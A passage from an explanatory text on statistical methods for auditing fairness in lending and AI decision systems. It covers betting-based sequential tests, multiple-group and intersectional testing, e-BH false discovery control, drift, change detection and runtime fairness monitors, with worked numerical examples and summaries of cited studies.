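| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.082 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 2,492 |
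| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.075 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 0.020 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2,711 |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 0.009 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1,257 |

Audits took an average of 191 queries when the gap was 0.17 and 2,349 when it was 0.09. The larger gap exceeds the tolerance by 12.2 points and the smaller one by 4.2. Under the 1/(Δ − ε)² rule, audits of the smaller gap would take about eight times as many queries if they were otherwise alike. They took twelve times as many, and this is an underestimate because the 2,349 average includes the quarter of runs that stopped at 4,000 queries without a verdict.

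The equal opportunity audits on Adult were inconclusive 70 to 80% of the time, with gaps only about 3 points above the tolerance. Only 3,362 people in the pool earned more than $50,000, so an inconclusive audit had already queried all of them. The auditor could then have calculated the pool's gap exactly, and the pool was the population that the researchers used to define the right answer. The sequential test didn't use this fact because it treated each person as a fresh draw from an unlimited population. The fixed-sample comparison queried the same 3,362 people and compared their gap with 0.05, so its perfect accuracy on these two models isn't evidence that a fixed sample works better.

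More detailed outputs shortened the statistical parity audits on Adult, as they did on ACS. For the model with a gap of 0.172, the average fell from 191 queries with decisions to 94 with scores and 77 with logits. Scores also helped with clearance, but logits did not. The model with an equal opportunity gap of 0.020 took 1,060 queries to clear with scores, compared with 2,711 with decisions. But the researchers had to set separate tolerances for scores and logits, so these audits may have finished faster partly because their tolerances made the test easier.

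### Why those thresholds carry no guarantee

The study's test divides the highest probability of the observed decisions under any pair of approval rates that violates the tolerance by the highest probability under any pair that complies. The auditor declares a violation when this ratio reaches 16 and clears the system when it falls to 0.21. These are Wald's thresholds for α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, which Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe as working rules, not exact guarantees.

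Wald's thresholds are approximate even for two fully specified hypotheses. Fischer and Ramdas show that these thresholds guarantee only a false alarm rate of at most α/(1 − β), which is 6.25% here, and a wrongful clearance rate of at most β/(1 − α), or 21%. In their simulation, both error rates were below target. The thresholds 1/α and β guarantee that neither rate exceeds its target.

A more serious problem is that maximising the likelihood selects the violation that best fits decisions the auditor has already seen. Suppose the first five applicants are three men, all approved, and two women, both refused. Approval rates of 100% and 0% give these decisions a probability of 1, while the best-fitting compliant rates, 63% and 58%, give them a probability of 0.044. The ratio is about 23, so the auditor declares a violation after five people. If a lender approves half of each sex and equal numbers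 apply, there is a 3.9% chance that the first five applicants will be three of one sex and two of the other, with one sex all approved and the other all refused. These false alarms use up most of the 5% allowance before the sixth applicant.

In the experiment, 2 of 20 runs at a gap of 0.009 ended in wrong rejections, which is consistent with this problem. But two wrong rejections in 20 runs would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 5%.

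To get a guarantee, the auditor can predict each decision from earlier decisions only, multiply together the probabilities she gave the actual decisions, and divide by the highest likelihood that any compliant rates give those decisions. If the system is compliant, whatever its true rates, this ratio never exceeds the wealth of a gambler in a fair game, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If she estimates each approval rate after adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal, the five applicants give a ratio of 1.9 instead of 23. She needs a separate reverse test to clear the system. She can also use the tolerance games above or, for a fixed pool, the bets for sampling without replacement.

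### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

All of these tests require someone to defend a tolerance in advance. Statisticians call a test for clearance an equivalence test and its tolerance the equivalence margin. Koobs and Koning argue that people can rarely justify a particular margin, and propose reporting the smallest one that the data support. At 2,400 pairs in the worked case, the auditor would report with 95% confidence that the gap is less than 4.9 points in either direction. A regulator can then accept the lender if it tolerates a gap of 5 points, but not if it tolerates only 3.

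The auditor can also choose the confidence level afterwards if she reports her wealth against each possible margin. For each margin, the table gives the smaller of the two wealths at 2,400 pairs, and 1 divided by that wealth. The second number is the level at which she can claim that the gap is below the margin.

| Margin | Wealth | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | $1.00 | no evidence |
| 4 points | $6.80 | 15% |
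| 5 points | $47 | 2.1% |
| 6 points | $318 | 0.3% |

An ordinary 95% limit is valid only for a level chosen beforehand, so the auditor can't browse the table and then pick a row. Koobs and Koning prove a weaker guarantee that lets her do this. If α̃ is the level she picks and she makes a false claim with probability p given that choice, then p/α̃ averages at most 1. A false claim at the 1% level therefore counts five times as much as one at 5%. Claims at the 2.1% level, taken alone, may still be wrong more than 2.1% of the time.

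Even with these methods, the auditor can't use the result to decide what gap is acceptable. If she finds an upper limit of 4.9 points and then sets a tolerance of 5, the lender is certain to pass. The limit is still valid, but the pass gives no further information. Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed margin is enough when a decision depends only on whether the gap exceeds a particular value, as it might if a law set a threshold. They advise regulators to stop requiring fixed margins in other cases, though the European Medicines Agency kept the requirement for drug trials in a draft guideline of November 2025.

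This argument works best for a regulator who wants to know how much harm a gap could do. In a dispute between a lender and its critics, a tolerance fixed in advance also prevents either side from adjusting the standard to suit the data. The auditor can meet both needs by stating the tolerance before she starts and publishing the full confidence sequence when she stops.

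## How are many groups and their intersections tested at once?

Separate audits of sex and age can both miss a gap between combinations of the two. Suppose a lender approves 60% of younger women and of older men, but only 40% of younger men and of older women, and the four groups are equally large. Men, women, younger applicants and older applicants then all have a 50% approval rate.

### How fast the groups multiply

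The auditor can also test intersections, but their number grows quickly as attributes are added. The table assumes two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and disability recorded as yes or no. The third column also counts broader groups, such as all women or all Black applicants over 60.

| Attributes | Finest groups | All groups | Average size of the finest groups among 10,000 applicants |
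|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Sex and race | 10 | 17 | 1,000 |
| Sex, race and age | 40 | 89 | 250 |
| Sex, race, age and disability | 80 | 269 | 125 |

Some real groups are far smaller than average. If half the applicants are women, 2% belong to a certain racial group, 15% are over 60, and these traits are unrelated, then 10,000 applicants include about 15 women over 60 from that racial group. Suppose the lender approves 45% of these women and 60% of everyone else. A gambler who pairs each of these women with one of the other applicants needs 134 pairs to reach $20 with the best λ. Getting that many pairs takes about 89,000 applicants.

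Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Forty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have an 87% chance of producing at least one. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) suggests a Bonferroni correction when membership in the groups is independent, and leaves overlapping groups aside. The correction is also safe for overlapping groups, just as it is for overlapping looks. With 89 groups, the gambler has to reach $1,780 in one of them instead of $20, which takes 335 pairs instead of 134, or 2.5 times as many. A group's rarity delays detection much more than the correction does. A group that made up half the applicants would supply 134 pairs within the first 268 people, while a rare group would need many more applicants.

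*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* switches to a Bayesian estimate when a group is too small for the usual normal approximation. This gives an interval at any sample size, but the intervals approach ordinary fixed-sample ones as data accumulates, so they don't correct for repeated checking.

### Three different claims

An auditor who tests ten groups might want to make any of these claims:

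- The lender treats at least one group differently. The null hypothesis, called the global null, is that it treats all ten alike.
- The lender treats this named group differently. The auditor usually wants at most a 5% chance of naming even one group wrongly.
- The lender treats most of the groups on this list differently. Here the auditor accepts some mistakes, but limits their average share of the list.

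The global claim needs the least evidence and may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to open an investigation. It doesn't support an accusation on behalf of older women, because the evidence may come from other groups.

### Averaging and multiplying wealth

Suppose each of the ten groups has its own gambler, who starts with $1 and bets on the difference between a member's decision and a non-member's. To test the global null at α = 0.05, the auditor must merge the ten results into one e-value and compare it with $20.

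| Wealth in the ten groups | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| One at $200, nine at $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Ten at $1.50 | $1.50 | $58 |
| Three at $17, seven at $0.30 | $5.31 | $1.07 |

Averaging is the same as dividing one dollar equally among the groups. The average is at least a tenth of the largest wealth, so the test rejects by the time any one group reaches $200, even if the gambler has lost everything in the others. It therefore rejects no later than the Bonferroni test, which waits for that to happen. If the auditor suspects one group from the start, she can divide the dollar unevenly. If she puts 50 cents on older women, the wealth for that group only has to reach $40.

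This average is valid under any dependence among the groups' results, like the average of two teams' results on the same applicants. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that no other rule that is valid under any dependence and treats the groups symmetrically can produce stronger evidence from the same results.

Multiplying is much better when many groups each show a little evidence, but the e-values must be independent, or each bet must be fair given the results of the earlier ones. Suppose instead that the ten results are always the same, and one fair bet multiplies every gambler's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.5 with equal probability. The product is then $58 half the time, so the auditor accuses a fair lender half the time. Real groups are less dependent than this, but women, Black women and older women share applicants. Even groups with no members in common are dependent if the auditor compares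 them all with the same white men.

Other rules fall between the average and the product. One averages the products of pairs of groups. In the last row of the table, neither the average nor the product of all the groups reaches $20, but the average over the 45 pairs is $21.70. This rule also needs independence, and the auditor has to choose it before she sees the results.

### A test that balances the two

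The auditor rarely knows in advance whether one group or many will show a gap. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) therefore put half the dollar on the average and half on the product. At worst, one of the two has to reach $40 instead of $20, the same small drawback as when any dollar is split between two bets.

They also derived upper bounds on the expected length of each test when every group's gambler uses the online Newton step. The table gives the terms that dominate when the gap is fixed, the number of groups (k) is large and α is very small.

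| Rule | One group differs | All k groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

The 1/k in the last column suggests that an audit of 250 groups could be 250 times faster than an audit of one, but this is misleading at any α that an auditor would use. If every group has a gap of Δ, the full bound for the product is of order

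ln(1/α)/(kΔ²) + ln(1/Δ²)/Δ² + ln(1/(kΔ⁴))/(kΔ⁴).

The middle term doesn't shrink as k grows. It arises because each group's gambler loses money while learning her bet, and the product multiplies these losses. With 250 groups and a gap of 0.1, the first term exceeds the middle one only if α is below 10<sup>−500</sup>.

The proof of the theorem on the product test assumes that the groups are independent, though the theorem doesn't list this assumption. The balanced test also needs independence, because half its money is in the product.

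Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams of data at α = 0.01, with an average deviation of 0.1 in the streams that had one. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

- With deviations in 1% of streams, the Bonferroni and averaging tests were fastest, and the balanced test was nearly as fast. The product test still hadn't rejected after 1,000 observations per stream. (The description of the set-up gives 5% instead of 1%.)
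- With deviations in 30%, all four tests took about equally long, and wealth typically crossed the threshold after 140 to 200 observations per stream.
- With deviations in 75%, the product and balanced tests typically needed 50 or fewer, and the other two took longer.

In the 30% and 75% settings, the product fell towards zero before it rose, so an auditor who stopped testing when her wealth was low would have missed the deviations.

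They also tested ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten groups defined by scan type and body part. Its predictions were off by at least 0.05 on average in eight groups, and the product and balanced tests were fastest. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and averaging tests were fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

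Every stream in these experiments delivered one new observation at each step, whereas loan applicants from different groups arrive at different rates. A gambler can leave her wealth in a rare group unchanged until its next member applies, but evidence from that group will build up slowly under any of the four rules.

### Flagging a list of groups

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged groups that the lender treats like everyone else, with the share counted as zero when the auditor flags none. The e-BH procedure, from *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020), keeps this rate at or below α. It adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, a standard method for p-values, to e-values.

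The auditor ranks the K groups from most to least wealth and compares the kth group's wealth with K/(αk). For ten groups and α = 0.05, the thresholds are $200, $100, $67, $50, $40, down to $20. She finds the lowest-ranked group that reaches its threshold, then flags it and every group above it. Suppose the top five groups have the wealth below, and the other five have $2 or less each.

| Place | Wealth | Threshold | Reached |
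|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $230 | $200 | yes |
| 2 | $140 | $100 | yes |
| 3 | $60 | $67 | no |
| 4 | $55 | $50 | yes |
| 5 | $4 | $40 | no |

The auditor flags the top four groups, including the one in third place that missed its own threshold.

If she flags R groups, each has at least $200/R, so each one's share of the list, 1/R, is at most its wealth divided by 200. The share of the list made up of fairly treated groups is therefore at most those groups' total wealth divided by 200. At most ten groups are fairly treated, and each has an expected wealth of at most $1, so this false share averages at most 10/200, or 5%. The proof uses only expected values, so it holds however the groups overlap.

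The auditor can't pick one group from the list and claim to have named it with a 5% risk of error. To name groups, she can require every collection of groups that includes the named one to average at least $20. If she wrongly names a fairly treated group, the collection of all fairly treated groups must average at least $20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. In the example, this rule names the groups with $230 and $140, while Bonferroni names only the first. (The other five groups have $2, $1, 70 cents, 40 cents and 10 cents.)

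Regardless of dependence, the auditor also has to fix the list of groups in advance, because she could otherwise lower the threshold for one group by adding others she expects to flag. Suppose there are ten groups, one of which the lender clearly mistreats. A second group needs $100 before she can flag it. If she adds 90 near-copies of the mistreated group, such as women aged 60 to 70 and women aged 60 to 71, she will probably flag all 91, and the next group then needs only about $22. Wang and Ramdas allow her to drop any groups after seeing their wealth, but she still has to use the original K in the thresholds.

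Without assumptions about the dependence between p-values, the BH procedure's bound on the false discovery rate for ten groups rises from 5% to 14.6%. Tang and colleagues use BH to flag groups in a fixed sample. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and assumes that no group's share of the population is close to zero. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves a similar large-sample result for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups when outcomes are yes or no. But e-BH tends to flag fewer groups than it could because, according to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), its actual false discovery rate is often far below the target.

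### One stopping time for every group

In a sequential audit, the auditor uses data from all the groups to decide when to stop, and this can break the guarantee even if the test for each group is valid on its own. Suppose the lender always gives married couples the same decision, but records the husband's a day before the wife's. The gambler in the women's stream makes a fair bet that will multiply her $1 by 1.5 or 0.5. The auditor already knows the outcome from the men's stream. If the auditor stops before the bet when it will lose and after it when it will win, the gambler's wealth averages $1.25, so it is no longer an e-value.

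Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, give a condition that prevents such leaks. Given the new applicants' features, the decisions about them must not depend on anything recorded earlier. Decisions in the same round can depend on each other in any way, so in this example the auditor can fix the problem by recording the decisions about both spouses in the same round.

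Flags can also disappear as wealth falls, which would be awkward for an auditor who has already announced them. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that if she stops collecting data on flagged groups, no flag is ever removed. She can also choose which of the remaining groups to sample next. In the paper's simulations, favouring groups whose evidence was strong or still uncertain took fewer samples than sampling all groups equally.

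### Finding groups that nobody listed

A model may fail people whom no list of protected attributes describes. *E-FairDrift*, a method from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, aims to detect harm that appears after deployment. It first searches for candidate subgroups using signals such as the model's confidence, errors and internal representations of people. It then monitors each subgroup with a separate e-process and applies e-BH at a common stopping time.

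In experiments, E-FairDrift detected harm to a hidden subgroup in 53% of data streams when the shift was of medium severity and in 77% when it was high. It did much better than monitoring the whole population and nearly as well as a monitor that knew the hidden groups. In 30 runs without a shift, neither E-FairDrift nor any method it was compared with raised an alarm. The abstract rightly calls this only a sanity check, since 30 runs without an alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 9.5%.

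An auditor who finds a subgroup by looking at a set of decisions can't then test it by betting on those same decisions. Suppose a lender treats 40 groups fairly, and each has five pairs in which the member and the non-member received different decisions. The chance that all five went against the member is 1 in 32 for any one group, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the 40 is 72%. If the auditor picks such a group and has the gambler bet λ = 0.9 on those five pairs, the gambler's wealth reaches $24.76, so the false alarm rate is at least 72%. If the gambler instead bets on new applicants from the group, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. *Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries* (2021) states the general principle for medical subgroups that the information used for selection must be independent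 of the information used for error control.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for patterns in the behaviour of other generative models. Without separating discovery from testing, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. When the researchers used half the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them with e-BH, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

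Part of that loss comes from fixing the maximum number of hypotheses beforehand. If an auditor allows for 100 subgroups but tests only 20, her first threshold at α = 0.05 is $2,000 instead of $400. The paper's own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. In return, it restricts the search. The search can use only a rough band for each hypothesis's wealth, and it must drop a hypothesis after a set number of rounds or once that hypothesis's wealth reaches a ceiling. In the experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

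### Choosing the next subgroup as results come in

The auditor doesn't need a separate discovery phase if she always uses past results to pick the next subgroup and then bets on a new observation. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies such an auditor. Each of the AI system's responses gets a score, such as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of the population (5% in the experiments) and has an average score below a threshold q. The auditor tests two opposed hypotheses.

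- Under the model's null, the system has no failure mode. Rejecting it means that the system fails the audit.
- Under the auditor's null, her way of choosing subgroups settles on subgroups below q within a budget of m observations. Rejecting it means that the system passes this particular audit.

Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen subgroup is 40%. A wrong answer multiplies her wealth by 0.60/0.15 = 4, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.40/0.85 ≈ 0.47. If accuracy is at least 85% in every subgroup, each bet is fair or unfavourable whichever subgroup she picks. She carries a single pool of money from bet to bet, so the threshold stays at $20 no matter how many subgroups she tries. However, rejection shows only that accuracy is below 85% in at least one subgroup, and doesn't identify which.

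The main theorem shows that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget m grows, if the auditor's strategy eventually concentrates on subgroups below q whenever a failure mode exists. With a weaker strategy, an audit may pass only because the auditor examined the wrong subgroups. The researchers also prove that before observation m, no valid test of the auditor's null can have power above α, because the auditor might still find a failure mode later. The two tests need no Bonferroni correction, since at most one of the two hypotheses can be true.

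Passing is weak evidence in practice, because the null hypothesis tested after observation m is false as soon as the auditor picks one subgroup that meets the threshold, even if she has found failure modes elsewhere.

One experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated model that did poorly in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could detect it with 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who had to learn where to look from the results needed more, but did much better than those with sampling plans fixed in advance, who often missed the weakness and passed the model. When the model had no weakness, none of the auditors reported one.

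The team then audited a language model that extracts 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. With q at 83%, the adaptive auditor shifted to sampling mostly from the weak categories. The best-performing version of the test adjusted its bets and allowed for a period of unsuccessful searching.

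Samples as small as 20 are enough to detect only severe failures. In the largest simulated failure, accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40%, against a threshold of 85%. If accuracy in the worst subgroup were 80%, even an auditor who knew which subgroup it was and made the best possible bets would need about 330 observations.

The test also doesn't check for dependence on a protected attribute. With q at 85%, a model that is correct for 95% of men and 86% of women passes despite the nine-point gap, while a model that is correct for 80% of each group fails.

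An auditor who cares about gaps between groups can keep the single game and change the bet. Before each pair, she picks a group, and the gambler bets on the difference between the lender's decisions on a member and a non-member. If the lender approves every group at the same rate, no choice of groups makes the game favourable, so the threshold is $20 even with 89 groups. Once she has rejected the global null, she can name one group by starting again with $1 and betting only on new applicants from that group. The threshold is still $20 if she tests only one group this way.

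## What happens when the model or the population changes during the audit?

Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, and after 500 pairs of applicants it switches to a new model that approves 50% of each. A gambler with the best λ usually passes $20 long before the switch, so the auditor correctly reports that the lender favoured men. But her finding doesn't apply to the new model. If the lender had instead switched from the equal model to the unequal one, an auditor who had cleared the equal model would have no evidence about the unequal one.

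### Fair so far and fair now

Cano and colleagues distinguish a system's average fairness over its whole history from its current fairness. If the lender in the example decides 500 pairs with each model, its average gap is 7.5 points and its current gap is zero. A lender can also have an average gap of zero without ever being fair, for example if it favours men by 10 points for 500 pairs and women by 10 points for the next 500.

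An auditor with complete records can calculate the gap in past decisions exactly, but she has to estimate the current gap, perhaps from decisions that an older model made. The future gap is even harder to estimate. Cano and colleagues show that if a system may change in any way, no monitor can give a valid interval for its long-run average, because the system could refuse everyone for any length of time and then approve everyone forever.

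For a system that may change, Chugg and colleagues write Δ<sub>t</sub> for the gap at step t and test these two hypotheses:

- Under the null hypothesis, Δ<sub>t</sub> = 0 at every step.
- Under the alternative, there is a step T after which Δ<sub>t</sub> is always above zero.

Under the null hypothesis, the approval rates for men and women can change as long as they stay equal. If a recession cuts both from 60% to 40%, the next difference between a man's decision and a woman's still averages zero. The gambler can therefore keep using the same bets, and the false alarm guarantee still holds.

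The two decisions in a pair must come from the same period. Suppose the lender approves 60% of all applicants in the first half of each month and 45% in the second half, when its budget runs low. If the auditor always pairs a man from the first half with a woman from the second, a gambler with the best λ reaches $20 after about 134 pairs, even though the lender treats men and women the same.

### How long detection takes

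If a gap opens after n fair pairs and never falls below Δ, Chugg and colleagues bound the expected number of pairs by a quantity of order

n + log(1/(Δ²α)) / Δ².

A fair period may do more than postpone the start of the audit, although the formula suggests otherwise. The formula leaves out constant factors, and the proof allows the delay after the change to be as long as the fair period itself. The table shows how much a fair period can matter. In it, the lender first approves 52.5% of each sex, then 60% of men and 45% of women, and decisions arrive in their expected proportions.

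| Fair pairs before the change | Pairs after the change, always betting 0.29 | Pairs after the change, dollar spread over all λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | 233 |
| 1,000 | 1,140 | 680 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 1,950 |

The gambler who always bets 0.29 loses money throughout the fair period and then has to win it back. Spreading the dollar over all λ helps because some of it goes to small bets that lose little, but a gambler who does this is still slow to respond after a long fair period.

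The theorem's proof also assumes that the differences all have the same sign, which Chugg and colleagues don't state. They define Δ<sub>t</sub> as an absolute difference, so the alternative includes a lender that alternates daily between a model favouring men and one favouring women. That lender's signed differences cancel when added up, and a gambler who learns a single λ from all the earlier pairs may never make money. If the auditor knows which model made each decision, she can treat the two models as strata and bet on each separately.

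Chugg and colleagues deliberately exclude temporary gaps from both hypotheses, because a test required to catch every short gap would need wealth to grow unreasonably fast. Suppose the lender favours men by 15 points for 100 pairs and then corrects the problem. If decisions have arrived in their expected proportions, a gambler who always bets 0.29 has about $9.40 at that point. All her later games are fair, so she has at most a 47% chance of ever reaching the $20 she needs to reject. If she reaches it, her rejection is correct, because the lender was not fair at every step. If she doesn't, the audit doesn't show whether there was a brief gap or none.

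### A census model replaced after 400 steps

Chugg and colleagues also tested drift on their census data. They used the adjusted "fair" model for the first 400 steps, then switched to the original model, which has a gap of 0.09. All the tests took longer to reject than they had without the fair period. The betting test kept its false alarm rate at or below α and rejected sooner than the corrected permutation test at the same false alarm rate. The corrected test's false alarm rate exceeded 10% in a noticeable share of cases, even though α was never set above 10%.

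Chugg and colleagues attribute this to drift. Shuffling group labels across the whole dataset is valid only if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply in the spring, when the lender approves 60% of all applicants, and 200 men and 800 women apply in the autumn, when it approves 45%. Over the year it approves 57% of men and 48% of women. A permutation test that shuffles labels across both seasons gives a p-value below 0.0001, even though the lender treated the sexes alike in each season. If a gambler instead bets on pairs of men and women from the same season, the expected profit is zero in both seasons.

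The census experiment doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because the adjusted model equalised only the groups' averages, which put the permutation test at a disadvantage even before the switch.

### When two drifting series look related

Drift is more troublesome for tests of independence, because two quantities that change over time can look related when neither affects the other. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* simulates a pair of series,

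X = 2c sin(t) + W and Y = 3c sin(t) + V,

where W and V are random noise with variance 1. If W and V are independent, X and Y are independent at any given moment. But both follow the same wave, so with c = 1 their correlation over the whole record is about 0.74. In the simulation, an ordinary kernel test with shuffled data raised too many false alarms. The sequential kernel test kept its false alarm rate within α, and it had high power when W and V really were correlated.

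The sequential test survives because it swaps attributes only between two neighbouring observations, which here share the same point on the wave. The paper requires that from one observation to the next, either the distribution of the attribute or the distribution of the score stays the same. Its proof shows that only changes within a pair matter. For sex and yes-or-no decisions, the average payoff of a swap under the null hypothesis is

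(change in the share of men) × (change in the approval rate),

where both changes are between the first applicant in the pair and the second. If either is zero, the game is fair.

If both the model and the population change, the auditor can accuse a lender that meets the criterion. Suppose 80% of morning applicants are men and the lender approves 60% of men and women alike, while 20% of afternoon applicants are men and it approves 45% of both. If the auditor pairs each morning applicant with an afternoon applicant, the gambler's average payoff is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. With the best λ, the gambler reaches $20 after about 254 pairs. Pairing applicants from the same half-day makes the game fair again.

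The paper's own example of a violation is much milder. Both distributions shift by an amount that shrinks quickly over time, which makes the game unfair, but the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds $1.001. The example proves that the guarantee needs some condition of this kind, but changes that recur in every pair are a greater concern for an auditor.

### Restarting the bet

The gambler responds slowly to a late change because by then she has already lost money or tied it up in poor bets. Change detection solves this by starting a new gambler with one dollar before every pair. If a gap appears at pair 10,001, the gambler who starts there still has her full dollar to bet.

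Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, describe two ways to combine the gamblers. The auditor can watch their total wealth, which generalises a classical method called Shiryaev–Roberts, or the wealth of the richest one, which generalises another called CUSUM. With a constant λ, she doesn't need to track them individually. If M is the current figure and g the next difference, she updates it to

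(M + 1)(1 + λg) for the total, or max(M, 1)(1 + λg) for the richest.

Ville's inequality no longer gives a threshold of $20, because a new gambler joins with $1 at each pair. If the games are fair, the gamblers' total after t pairs has an expected value of t dollars. More generally, at any stopping time the expected total is at most the expected number of pairs. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the total reaches $10,000, the average wait for a false alarm, called the average run length, is therefore at least 10,000 pairs. The same threshold is valid for the richest gambler, who never has more than the total.

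The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. The table gives this delay for the lender whose approval rates change to 60% and 45%, assuming that the auditor watches the richest gambler, λ is 0.29 and decisions arrive in their expected proportions.

| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed average run length | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 pairs | 309 pairs |
| $10,000 | 10,000 pairs | 411 pairs |
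| $100,000 | 100,000 pairs | 514 pairs |

Multiplying the guaranteed run length by ten adds only about 103 pairs to the delay, because wealth grows exponentially after the change. The delay also no longer depends on how long the lender was fair beforehand.

### What permanent monitoring can promise

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that if nothing ever changes, a detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because any chance of it staying silent forever would make the average run length infinite. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a false alarm within twice the average run length is at least 50%.

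A permanent monitor can still limit false alarms over a fixed period. The chance of a false alarm within the first T pairs is at most T divided by the threshold, by the argument about total wealth. If the lender decides 5,000 pairs a year and the threshold is $100,000, the chance is at most 5% in the first year. An auditor who restarts the monitor every January has the same guarantee each year, but the chance of at least one false alarm over twenty years could reach 64%. An alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to start a new audit, but it is weaker evidence than a rejection from a test whose false alarm rate is 5% however long it runs.

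Dandapanthula and Ramdas call the general version of this limit "error over patience", which is the error rate when monitoring stops divided by the expected time until it stops. They extend it to many groups by using the running totals in the e-BH procedure. E-FairDrift instead uses ordinary e-processes.

The auditor can keep the lifetime false alarm rate at 5% by dividing $1 among gamblers, one starting at each pair. For example, she can give $1/(j(j + 1)) to the gambler who starts at pair j, so the first three get 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of a dollar. The shares add up to $1, so she can use the $20 threshold again. But late gamblers start with very little, so the detection delay grows slowly and without limit the later a gap opens. With λ = 0.29, detecting the 15-point gap takes at most about 750 pairs if it opens after 1,000 fair pairs, and at most about 960 if it opens after 10,000.

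She therefore has to choose between a fixed limit on the delay, however late the change comes, and a 5% limit on the chance of ever accusing a fair lender. The first means that false alarms will eventually happen, and the second means that detection is slower the longer the lender has been fair.

### Runtime fairness monitors

Computer scientists who check software while it runs have also built fairness monitors. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) models the system as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state. For a bank, the states record an applicant's group and credit score and whether the bank grants the loan. The probabilities are unknown, but after each event the monitor updates an interval for a chosen measure, such as the gap in approval rates. In the paper's experiments, each update took less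 than a millisecond.

If the monitor observes only part of the state, for example the group but not the credit score, it needs stronger assumptions. The chain must already have settled into its long-run behaviour, and the auditor must know a bound on how quickly the influence of its past states fades. These assumptions are hard to defend just after a lender has changed its model.

An interval can be valid at each moment separately or at all moments at once, and Henzinger and colleagues offer both kinds. A monitor of the first kind has a small chance of error at each step, and Cano and colleagues point out that it will almost surely be wrong at least once if it runs forever. An auditor who checks the monitor every day and acts on the first alarming interval needs the second kind, called a confidence sequence.

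*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler tool that calculates the observed rates over the full history or a sliding window, plots them, and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. The auditor writes the criterion as a short formula and can pull the rates towards a prior value when there is little data.

| Monitor | What it estimates | When its interval is valid |
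|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues, earlier version | A measure of a system with fixed but unknown probabilities | At each moment separately |
| Henzinger and colleagues, 2025 version | The same | At each moment separately, or at all moments at once |
| Henzinger and colleagues, separate monitor for changing populations | Long-run fairness when people respond to the system's decisions | At each moment separately |
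| FairMon | The observed gap, in the whole history or a recent window | No interval |

Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon on the Google Play Store's moderation decisions from December 2025, which the European Union publishes in a database. The share of automated decisions stayed above 90% for Italian and English content. For German content it often fell below 80%, then approached 100% at weekends. A sliding window can show this weekly pattern, which an average over the whole month would have hidden.

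The observed gap exactly describes the decisions in the window, but in a small window it is a poor estimate of the gap between the system's underlying rates. Suppose a lender's underlying approval rate is 50% for both men and women, and the window holds 100 of each. The observed gap then has about a 44% chance of exceeding a tolerance of 5 points at any given check. A window large enough to make such false alarms rare may cover several versions of the model. An auditor who uses FairMon to find suspicious patterns should confirm them on new decisions with a test that controls false alarms.

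### The same model name a year later

All these methods assume that the auditor keeps receiving decisions. In practice, she may audit a system once and rely on the result for months, even though the lender or employer rents its model from a provider who can change it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated one audit three times over 13 months. Language models from up to five providers read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each study, the pitches were the same for every founder, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. Each run covered 216 profiles, repeated 25 times, and the whole study used 248,400 requests.

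Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier through the same service a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts. The table gives the effect of each characteristic on the amount invested, as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The baselines are White American names for origin and American universities for university.

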